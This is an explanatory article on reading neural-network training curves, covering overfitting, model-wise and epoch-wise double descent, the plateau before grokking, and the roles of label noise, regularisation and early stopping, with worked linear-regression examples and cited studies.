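# Double descent, grokking and overfitting: how to read training curves in small-data neural networks

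## What does a training curve show, and when does it look like overfitting?

A training curve shows how well a neural network does on its training examples as training goes on. People mostly plot it beside a matching curve for new examples to detect overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples well but does badly on others. Two other phenomena can be mistaken for overfitting. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, either as the network grows or as training continues. In grokking, a network answers nearly all its training examples correctly but does poorly on new ones for a long time before its test accuracy jumps. Both look like ordinary overfitting for part of their course. This resemblance causes the most trouble when examples are few, because a network can then easily fit all of them and hardly any can be spared for testing.

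### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as an image into an answer such as "cat". In a classification task the output is a probability for each possible class, and the class with the highest probability counts as the answer. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels. The usual method is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. At each step the computer works out how the loss J changes with each weight θ and moves that weight slightly downhill:

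θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of training examples, and one pass through the full training set is an epoch. Most training curves have epochs or steps on the horizontal axis.

A network that had only memorized its training examples would score perfectly on them but might be useless on anything else. Practitioners therefore divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the weights only on the training set. They use the validation set to decide when to stop training or which version of the network to keep, and the test set to estimate final performance on new examples from the same source. The test set has to be separate from the validation set because, as Hanada points out, choosing a model by its test score fits the choice to the test set, so the score no longer measures performance on new data. Researchers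 who study training itself plot test performance at every epoch, while in ordinary work people plot validation performance instead.

### Loss and accuracy can part ways

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Training error and test error are the shares of wrong answers on the training examples and on new ones. Loss also depends on confidence. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. Each example's term is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

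A test set has ten photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and p is the probability a network gives to the correct label. At epoch 20 the network gets eight right, with p = 0.8 for each, and two wrong, with p = 0.4 for each. The test loss is (8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.916) / 10 = 0.36. At epoch 60 it gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, but its probabilities are more extreme, with p = 0.95 for each of the eight and p = 0.02 for each of the two. The test loss is now (8 × 0.051 + 2 × 3.912) / 10 = 0.82. Accuracy is still 80% and the loss fell on eight of the ten photographs, but the average loss more than doubled because the loss on each of the other two rose from 0.916 to 3.912.

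In real networks too, validation loss can rise while accuracy barely changes. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, recorded each epoch of a small network's training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 4 and 9, the training loss fell from 0.66 to 0.16 and the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.13, while validation accuracy went from 73.7% to 73.6%. To explain such a rise, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, split the test examples into those that a larger network classified correctly and those it got wrong. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified examples, while the loss on the correctly classified ones kept falling.

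The explanation is that cross-entropy reaches zero only when every p equals 1, which would take infinitely large weights. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the training loss by scaling up the weights, which makes every answer more confident, including the wrong ones. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2017) proves a version of this for linear classifiers, which divide the classes with a flat boundary, when such a boundary can classify every training example correctly. After t steps, the weights have grown roughly in proportion to log t and the training loss has shrunk like 1/t. If the boundary that training approaches puts even one validation example on the wrong side, the validation loss rises at least in proportion to log t. Meanwhile, the boundary may be improving, since its distance from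 the nearest training examples keeps growing.

The theorem does not cover whole deep networks, but a network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 followed the pattern. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Of the six epochs they tabulate, the first has both the lowest validation loss and the highest validation error. *Learning from few examples* (2022), a study of retinal photographs, also reports that with small medical datasets, validation loss rose for most of the training run while accuracy kept improving. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the same divergence in language models, which kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had begun to rise. These tests depend on which option has the lowest loss, so the absolute level of the loss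 matters little.

A rising test loss is thus weak evidence that a network has become worse at choosing the right answer, but it matters to anyone who relies on the network's probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits cross-entropy into calibration error, which comes from too much or too little confidence, and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither.

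### Memorisation, noise and the classical account

Hanada illustrates overfitting with six data points scattered around the curve y = x². A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, enough to pass through all six points exactly, but in doing so it fits the scatter along with the curve, and it swings wildly outside the range of the data. Fitting the training set with zero or almost zero error is called interpolation.

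In classification, the counterpart of scatter is label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, whether accidental or deliberate. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", no sound rule about cats gives that answer, so a network that gives it has memorised the example. Memorisation here means fitting examples one by one, without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. As Nikolaou (2026) recalls in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, neural networks can fit training sets with randomly reassigned labels, which have no rule to learn. But interpolation does not prove memorisation, because a network that has learned the true rule from clean labels also has zero training error.

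The classical account of overfitting is the trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. For a numerical prediction and squared error, the expected test error at any input is then an exact sum:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one training set to the next, and noise is the part of the data that no model can predict. A straight line fitted to Hanada's points always misses the bend, so it has high bias, but its variance is low because it changes little when the points change. The degree-five polynomial can follow the bend, but it has high variance because it also fits the noise in each training set.

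As a model becomes more flexible, its bias usually falls and its variance usually rises. On the classical view, test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with the best model somewhere in the middle and interpolating models far up the right-hand side. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) write in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that classical theory, taken literally, suggests an interpolating model will typically do no better on new data than a random function. The decomposition of test error into bias and variance terms is a mathematical identity, so experiments can't contradict it, but the U shape also depends on how those terms change with flexibility, and they may not change as expected.

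The classical account suggests two standard remedies. The first, weight decay, shrinks the weights a little at every step, typically by adding a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a training set contains a few white dogs and no white cats. The false rule "white means dog" would lower the loss on only those few examples, and Hanada argues that this reduction may be smaller than the penalty for the weights the rule needs. A rule that helps with most of the examples lowers the loss by more than its penalty. Weight decay also counteracts the growth in confidence described above, which depends on ever larger weights.

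Early stopping ends training when performance on the validation set stops improving. The reasoning is that a network tends to learn broad patterns first, because they lower the loss most, and chance details of the training set later. In a common version, training stops after a fixed number of epochs without improvement, called the patience, and the practitioner keeps the best checkpoint, the weights saved at the epoch with the best validation performance.

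Early stopping assumes that a curve that has stalled for long enough will not recover. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested that assumption by training networks to the end of a fixed schedule and then working out where early stopping would have ended each run. On 26 tabular datasets, they trained with cross-entropy loss and used validation accuracy to choose a checkpoint. When the checkpoint could come from anywhere in the run, one run in twenty lost more than about 10% of its best test accuracy. With early stopping at a patience of 20 epochs, one run in twenty lost more than about 20%. Some of the better checkpoints came after the stopping point. No single validation measure was best in every setting.

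### One training curve, several readings

At least three different situations can lead to 100% training accuracy with poor or unknown test performance, so this result alone does not establish overfitting. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) reports that the most common misconception among students is declaring overfitting from the training loss alone, which carries too little information to assess generalisation. One of its examples is "A training loss of zero means it is overfitting".

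A network that fits its training set well but performs poorly on test data may be in one of three states. It may be overfitting in a lasting way that further training under the same settings will not fix. It may be at the peak of a double-descent curve, near the interpolation threshold, which is the model size, training time or sample count at which the training procedure can only just fit the training data exactly. Test error falls again beyond this peak. Or the network may be on the plateau before grokking, where it has memorised the training set but its answers do not yet reflect a rule that generalises.

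Overfitting may also be benign, meaning that the model interpolates noisy training data with little harm to its test performance. How much harm counts as little is a matter of degree. Mallinar and colleagues use a strict definition, under which test error must approach the lowest attainable value as the training set grows. The interpolating networks they trained on noisy labels didn't meet this definition. They called these networks "tempered" because test error levelled off above the lowest attainable value, and higher with more label noise, but stayed well below the error of random guessing. For an ordinary network with some wrong labels, moderate harm is more likely than benign overfitting.

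| Reading | Training curve | Test curve | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting overfitting | Error falls to about zero and stays there | Error stays high, or falls and then rises for good | No repair under the same settings |
| Peak of epoch-wise double descent | Error falls and is just reaching about zero | Error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again | Error comes down from the peak |
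| Plateau before grokking | Error falls to about zero early and stays there | Error stays high for a long time, then drops suddenly | Test accuracy jumps, possibly after a very long wait |
| Benign overfitting | Error falls to about zero and stays there | Error ends low despite the noise | Little change, and little to repair |

The double-descent row describes the epoch-wise form, in which the peak in test error appears as training continues. Test error can also peak as model size increases. If a network is at that peak, a larger network would do better, but training the same network for more epochs may not help.

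Timing is the one slight clue in the training column. An epoch-wise peak should occur near the point where training error reaches zero, so it is a less likely explanation for a rise in test error long afterwards. Otherwise the entries are nearly identical, and the final training error doesn't help to tell them apart. Nikolaou gives an example with five learning methods, none of them a neural network, on a task where wrong labels give even the ideal rule a 15% error rate. With 4,096 training examples, all five had a training error of 0.1%, but their test errors ranged from 15.1% for a method designed to memorise harmlessly, through 15.5% for a random forest, to 28.1% for a single decision tree.

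The readings differ mainly in the test curve, and a validation set is the usual way to see it. With a hundred labelled examples, each one held back is one fewer to train on, and many small projects hold back none. They then have only the training column of the table to help them decide whether to stop, keep training or change the network.

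## Why can test error peak and then fall as a network gets larger?

The peak in test error near the interpolation threshold also appears in linear regression, where a short calculation gives its position. Most explanations of the peak in deep networks start from that calculation.

### Early observations and a name

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data and varied the number of examples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that error is highest when there are exactly as many examples as features and falls on either side. Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000 by varying the number of features.

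Belkin, Hsu and colleagues later introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They fitted two-layer models to 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first layer was random and frozen, so training changed only the readout, the final linear layer that turns features into an answer. Test error followed a U shape up to 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. When they trained every layer of a small network on 4,000 digits, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units. This was ten times the number of examples because the network had to fit ten output numbers per example, one for each class.

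Belkin and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had overlooked the peak because it covers only a narrow range of sizes and because early stopping and regularisation (any method that restrains the fit, such as weight decay) flatten it. Loog and colleagues replied that researchers had not overlooked it. They also pointed out that some methods seem to have no peak. In Duin's experiments, the error of the linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, changed monotonically.

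### The peak in linear regression

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p independent features that have mean zero and variance one. Each label is y = x·β + noise, where β holds the true coefficients. The squares of these coefficients sum to r², and the noise has variance s². In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculate the excess error, which is the expected squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free answer for a new input. For these features, it equals the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and β.

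When p is smaller than n, exactly one set of coefficients fits the training data best. If X is the data matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, the fitted coefficients miss β by

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ · noise

The squared length of this vector, averaged over the noise, is s² · Σ 1/γᵢ², where the γᵢ are the singular values of X. Each γᵢ measures how widely the training inputs spread along one of p perpendicular directions. As n and p grow with their ratio g = p/n held fixed, the sum approaches g/(1−g).

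When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent arrives at it without any instruction to do so if it starts from zero, because every step adds some combination of the training inputs and so never leaves the directions they span. There are only n such directions out of p. The part of β that lies outside them is lost, and on average that is a share 1 − n/p of r². The noise still contributes a sum of the same kind as before, with the roles of n and p exchanged. In the limit, then,

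excess error = s² · g/(1−g) for g below 1

excess error = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g−1) for g above 1

The table works this out for r² = 1 and s² = 0.25.

| g (parameters / samples) | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

At g = 1 the error is infinite. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1, much lower than that of the fits at g = 0.9 and g = 1.1. In the second descent, the error falls to a minimum of 0.75 at g = 2, then climbs slowly back towards 1. The error is lower than 0.75 for every value of g below 0.75, so in this simplest case the second descent does not reach as low an error as the first.

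The reason is that this setup assumes even the smallest model contains every feature that affects the label, so a larger model only has more coefficients to estimate from the same data. Real models lack some of these features when they are small, so Hastie and colleagues also let the label depend on features outside the model. The missing features act like extra label noise, which produces a peak even when the labels are clean, and each feature added to the model removes some of that extra noise. If the missing features' contribution shrinks slowly enough as the model grows, and the signal is stronger than the noise in the labels, the lowest error lies beyond the threshold. In another version, every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden quantities that determine the label. The error then falls steadily beyond the threshold, because more measurements average out more of the measurement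 noise.

Whether a neural network's test error gets lower in the first descent or the second also depends on the data. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports that, after long training, smaller networks had lower test error than larger ones when label noise was high, and larger networks had lower test error when it was low.

### Where the blow-up comes from

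The sum of 1/γᵢ² explains the height of the peak. The squares γᵢ² are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, and a small one means that the training inputs hardly vary in that direction. Fitting the labels exactly divides the noise in each direction by γᵢ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient is off by about 0.05 when γᵢ is 10 and by about 5 when γᵢ is 0.1. New inputs vary as much in a direction with small γᵢ as in any other, so the coefficient's error has its full effect on the test error even though it doesn't show up in the training error.

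Small singular values appear when p is close to n. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a feature can never raise the smallest singular value while there are fewer features than examples, and can never lower it once the two numbers are equal. The smallest singular value is therefore lowest at the threshold, where p = n.

Beyond the threshold, a model can match the same labels with smaller coefficients because the fit is spread over more columns. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fits that both pass through the same ten data points with a single input variable. The fit with 40 random features had a coefficient norm of about 695 (after scaling for the number of features) and swung sharply between the points, while the fit with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159 and looked smooth.

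Deep networks have no fixed data matrix, because their features change during training. The nearest counterpart is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. The trace of its inverse corresponds to the sum of 1/γᵢ² in the linear account. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) found that, in networks trained on three image and digit datasets, the smallest 0.5% of the Hessian's eigenvalues accounted for at least 60% of this trace near the threshold. This result is consistent with the linear account but does not derive the peak for deep networks. According to a 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, rigorous descriptions of the peak exist for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but nonlinear deep networks remain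 more complex.

### The peak in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in the kinds of networks practitioners use. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that differed only in width. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width where training error reached about zero, and then fell again.

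Without added label noise, the CIFAR-10 curve had only a plateau near the threshold. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked even with the original labels. Label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. This shift is better evidence for the role of the threshold than any single curve, because a peak with an unrelated cause would not be expected to move with the threshold.

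Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, attribute double descent to imperfect models trained on noisy data. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a proxy for a broader mismatch between the data and what the model family can express. They give the example of wrong labels that follow a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn. These labels contain no noise, but to the network they would be indistinguishable from random errors, so the peak would be the same. The linear calculation supports this view, because features missing from the model have the same effect as noise.

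More training data can also make a network perform worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 samples. The larger set generally gave a lower test loss, but it also moved the peak to larger models, so some models of intermediate size did worse with 18,000 samples than with 4,000. The effect was milder in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where four times as many examples brought no improvement over a range of model sizes.

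The same pattern occurs in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), their test loss peaks at the smallest size for which the training loss comes close to zero. Studies of how language models improve with size generally show no peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar restraints may explain this. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that many of their peaks disappeared when they stopped each run at its best epoch, but the peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise remained.

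### Effective model complexity

In linear regression the threshold lies where parameters equal samples. No such simple count works for deep networks, because the number of examples a network can fit also depends on the labels, the optimiser and the length of training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a whole training procedure T:

EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

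S is a random training set of n examples from a given source, T(S) is the classifier the procedure produces from it, and Error_S is that classifier's error on S. The expectation E averages over training sets, and ε is a small tolerance. EMC is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit almost perfectly on average. Longer training raises EMC, so a peak can also appear over epochs.

The hypothesis is that any change that raises EMC will lower test error if EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than the number of training examples. If the two are about equal, raising EMC may either lower or raise test error. This accounts for the translation result, because a network with an EMC far above 4,000 but close to 18,000 is well past the threshold with the smaller dataset and near it with the larger one.

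Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal: they have no principled way to choose ε, which they set to 0.1, and no precise definition of "sufficiently". The width of the critical interval around the threshold also depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. These gaps limit what the hypothesis can predict. If a larger network does slightly worse than a smaller one, someone can always say that both were inside the interval, although a large peak far from the threshold would count against the hypothesis.

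Measuring EMC doesn't require a validation set, because its definition uses only training error. One could train on larger and larger samples until the network no longer fits them. With a hundred examples, however, the network will usually fit them all, which shows only that EMC is at least a hundred. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, the threshold for ten classes and a hundred examples is around a thousand parameters, and most networks in use are far larger. They expect large networks on small datasets to be well past the threshold, where training to zero error often works well. If such a network has poor test performance after long training, a model-wise peak is therefore an unlikely explanation.

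### Why averaging helps most at the peak

If the peak consists mainly of variance, averaging several models should flatten it. Averaging five linear fits that share the same training inputs but have independent label noise leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by five. In the example above, this reduces the excess error from 2.59 to 0.59 at g = 1.1, but only from 0.93 to 0.91 at g = 10, where almost all of the excess error is bias.

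Nakkiran and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ResNet18s. They trained five networks of each width, redrawing the 15% of wrong labels each time, and combined the five networks' predictions by vote. This improved test error most around the threshold. Their explanation is that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training set, so even slightly wrong labels distort the whole function. A much larger network has many ways to fit the training set, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels while still doing well elsewhere.

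The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same labels, including the wrong ones, so averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members, such as the part that depends on the random starting weights. That part can still be large. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Individual networks had the usual peak in test cross-entropy, but the peak disappeared when probabilities were averaged over several runs of a randomised form of gradient descent.

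### Is the peak an artefact of counting parameters?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the double-descent curves for simpler methods join two different curves end to end. Its clearest example is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the training data and could grow no further, then added more trees. Both steps add parameters, but the first makes one tree more flexible and the second averages over many.

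Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied one thing at a time. When they added leaves and kept the number of trees fixed, test error followed an ordinary U or L shape. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. The peak occurred where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

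Curth and colleagues find that adding features to a linear regression also has two separate effects. Until the number of features, p, reaches the number of training examples, n, each new feature adds a direction that the model fits to the labels. After that, the number of fitted directions stays at n, because n examples cannot determine more, and extra features only improve the choice of those n directions. By controlling the two effects separately, Curth and colleagues could put the peak at other values of p, produce several peaks, and obtain a second descent in models that never fit the training labels exactly. When they replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again.

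This argument is convincing for forests, since few people would call a tree and an average of a thousand trees two sizes of the same model. For linear regression, it is closer to a second description of the same mathematics. The better directions are those with larger singular values, and the error falls for the reason already given. Adding features without regularisation still produces a peak in test error at p = n. But the argument does undermine the claim that the second descent refutes the classical bias-variance trade-off, because a model with more parameters may be simpler in the sense that matters for that trade-off. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the related point that, in the second descent, larger models can reach a similar training loss and yet be more compressible.

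Curth and colleagues do not settle whether their explanation applies to deep networks. Widening a ResNet does not appear to involve a change of method partway through, but the same seemed true of linear regression until they showed otherwise.

### Tuned regularisation can remove the peak

The peak comes from dividing by small singular values, so a penalty that prevents this should remove it. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss, much as weight decay does in a network. Along each direction, the contribution of the noise changes from s²/γᵢ² to s²γᵢ²/(γᵢ² + λ)², which goes to zero as γᵢ does. The penalty also introduces some bias, because it shrinks the estimates of the true coefficients.

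Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that for independent Gaussian features the best penalty is λ = p·s²/r², whatever the number of examples. With this penalty, each direction contributes s²/(γᵢ² + λ) to the excess error. Adding an example never reduces any singular value γᵢ, so more data never increases the excess error on average. They prove a similar result for model size. For the five values of g in the table above, the best penalty gives excess errors of about 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92. The improvement is more than fivefold close to the threshold but negligible at g = 10.

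The proofs do not extend to every kind of data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a small example, with one clean feature and one very noisy one, in which even the best penalty gives a slightly higher expected error with two training examples than with one. They also tested weight decay on five-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The peak remained when weight decay was too weak, but with the best amount for each width, test error mostly fell steadily as width increased. The best amount varied with width, so it has to be tuned, usually with a validation set. For ridge regression, Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a fit to all the others, finds the best penalty as the dataset grows. They expect a similar result for early stopping but do not prove it.

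### More than one peak

If small singular values cause the peak, the error should peak again wherever a new group of them appears. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) show this with 30 features, 15 of which have ten times the variance of the rest. As they added examples, the error of unregularised regression peaked near 15, where the number of examples equals the number of high-variance features, and again at 30, where it equals the total number of features.

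*New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that pooling training data from several sources can also produce several peaks in test error. The sources follow the same rule but differ in scale, like hospitals that record the same measurements in different units. The model has a random, frozen linear layer and a trained readout. If the scales are far enough apart and the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, test error peaks once for each source. Each peak occurs when the width equals the number of examples from that source and all larger-scale sources combined. With 300 large-scale examples and 700 small-scale ones, the peaks lie near widths of 300 and 1,000. At a width of 300, the model can only just fit the large-scale examples, which dominate the loss.

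These peaks can occur without label noise or a nonlinear network. The multiple peaks in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, by contrast, come from fitting noisy labels. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob confirmed the effect in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though their theory covers only random-feature models.

For a small dataset pooled from several sites, it may therefore be impossible to locate every peak from the total number of examples. Training loss is already low at the earlier peak because the small-scale examples add little to it, so a low training loss does not show that the model is past its last threshold.

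## Why can test error rise and then fall as training continues?

Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network should pass the interpolation threshold partway through training, and its test error may peak there. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise to look for this epoch-wise peak.

### Large, medium and small networks

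In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, test error in large networks fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation point, where training error approached zero, and then fell again. The peak moved with the interpolation point, and the second fall occurred with all three optimisers they tried and with three learning-rate schedules. Medium-sized networks only just fitted the training set by the end of the run. Their test error followed a U shape, so stopping early gave the best result. Small networks never fitted the training set, and their test error declined throughout.

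*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar dependence on size in convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, again with 20% label noise. Within 4,000 epochs, test error fell a second time only in networks wide enough to interpolate the training data.

Label noise seems to matter more for epoch-wise peaks than for model-wise ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found a model-wise peak in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 even with the original labels, but no epoch-wise peak in any run without added noise.

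Language models trained repeatedly on the same text often have no second descent either. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), validation loss followed a single U-shaped curve, reaching its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs, and sooner for larger models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) draws on 24,000 training runs and reports that validation loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of data. Both papers measured loss, which can rise from overconfidence alone, so these results do not show that the models' answers got worse.

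### When early stopping misses the better minimum

Early stopping reduces accuracy only if the second minimum of test error is lower than the first. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) tested when this occurs by training ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10, with random labels on between 0 and 10% of the images. They averaged ten runs for each combination of width and label noise.

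With clean labels, test error fell steadily at every width. In the standard network (width 64), a small bump appeared at 2.5% label noise, and test error was lowest at the end of training for noise levels from 2.5% to 5%. In a wider network (width 92), the same was true from 2.5% to 7.5%. At 10% noise, both networks had a strong bump, and test error never fell back to its first minimum, so early stopping gave the better result.

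In one case at 10% noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a final error below the first minimum. Their network was wider still, at 128, which suggests that the upper noise limit rises with width, although the two groups also used different training settings. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) also places the better second minimum at low noise, around 5%, and recommends a long patience in such cases. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) treats CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels as a typical example.

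These percentages are hard to apply to another dataset. People seldom know what share of their labels is wrong, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than a small project has.

### Two explanations

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the epoch-wise peak the same way they explain the model-wise one. Wrong labels raise test error most when the network can only just fit them, and further training takes the network past that point. This complexity explanation fits the timing of the peak and its absence in small networks.

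The alternative explanation is that a network learns some features faster than others. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes how the fast features overfit while the slower ones are only starting to fit. Test error rises during this overfitting and falls again once the slow features contribute enough.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive this learning-speed account for linear regression with independent features and far fewer features than examples. A feature has variance v and true coefficient b. Gradient descent starts from a coefficient of zero and uses learning rate η for it. Each step closes a share ηv of the remaining gap, so after t steps the share still to learn is

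q = (1 − ηv)ᵗ

With n examples and label noise of variance s², the feature contributes approximately

U(t) = v·b²·q² + (s²/n)·(1 − q)²

to the excess error. The first term is bias, the signal that the model has not yet learned. It shrinks as q falls from 1 to 0. The second is variance, the noise that the model has absorbed, and it grows. Their sum is U-shaped over time, and a feature with a larger ηv reaches its minimum sooner. The total excess error is the sum of these curves over all features. If their minima come at very different times, the total can fall, rise and fall again.

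### A two-feature example

Suppose the fast feature has v = 1 and b = 1, and the slow one has v = 0.01 and b = 10, so each has a signal of v·b² = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, the fast feature closes 10% of its gap at each step and the slow one closes 0.1%. There are 100 examples, and the noise variance is 50, exaggerated to make the effect visible with only two features.

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Excess error | Excess error at equal speeds |
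|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| 38 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The excess error reaches a first minimum of 1.31 at step 11. It then rises to 1.41 because the model is fitting noise with the fast feature and has barely learned the slow one. By step 1,100, learning the slow feature has reduced the error to 0.83, so stopping at the first minimum would have missed a much better model. After that, the model fits noise with the slow feature too, and the error ends at 1.00.

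In the last column, the learning rate for the slow feature is 10 instead of 0.1, so both features' coefficients close 10% of the remaining gap to their final values at each step. The two error curves then have the same shape and add up to a single U without the bump. The lowest error is 0.67, which is lower than either minimum at unequal speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz prove more generally that early stopping works best when the learning rates make every feature's curve reach its minimum at the same step. The final error in this example is the same at either learning rate because the coefficients converge to the same values.

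Changing only the noise reproduces the pattern that Stephenson and Lee found in ResNets. With a noise variance of 10, the fast feature's curve hardly rises after its minimum, and the slow feature's steady improvement hides the rise. With a variance of 150, the test error curve has a large bump, but its first minimum, 1.59, is lower than its second, 2.10. Stopping at the first minimum misses a lower test error only when the noise is intermediate.

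The model in this example never comes near the interpolation threshold, because two coefficients cannot fit 100 noisy labels exactly, however long training lasts. Its test error still rises and then falls, so the complexity account can't explain every epoch-wise bump, although it might still be right for deep networks.

### How slow features and weight decay change the curve

A slow feature can produce a second descent only if it carries enough signal relative to the noise it absorbs. The slow feature in the example carries enough because its coefficient is large. Stephenson and Lee built a linear model in which label noise affects only the fast directions, so everything the model learns late is useful. Depending on the noise and the ratio of features to examples, test error in their model may or may not have a bump, and in either case the best stopping point may be early or at the end.

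Pezeshki and colleagues derived formulas for test error over time in a linear model with two groups of features on different scales. When the ratio between the scales was 100, test error had a second descent. When it was 100,000, the model learned one group too slowly for a second descent to appear in any realistic training run, so the curve looked like ordinary overfitting.

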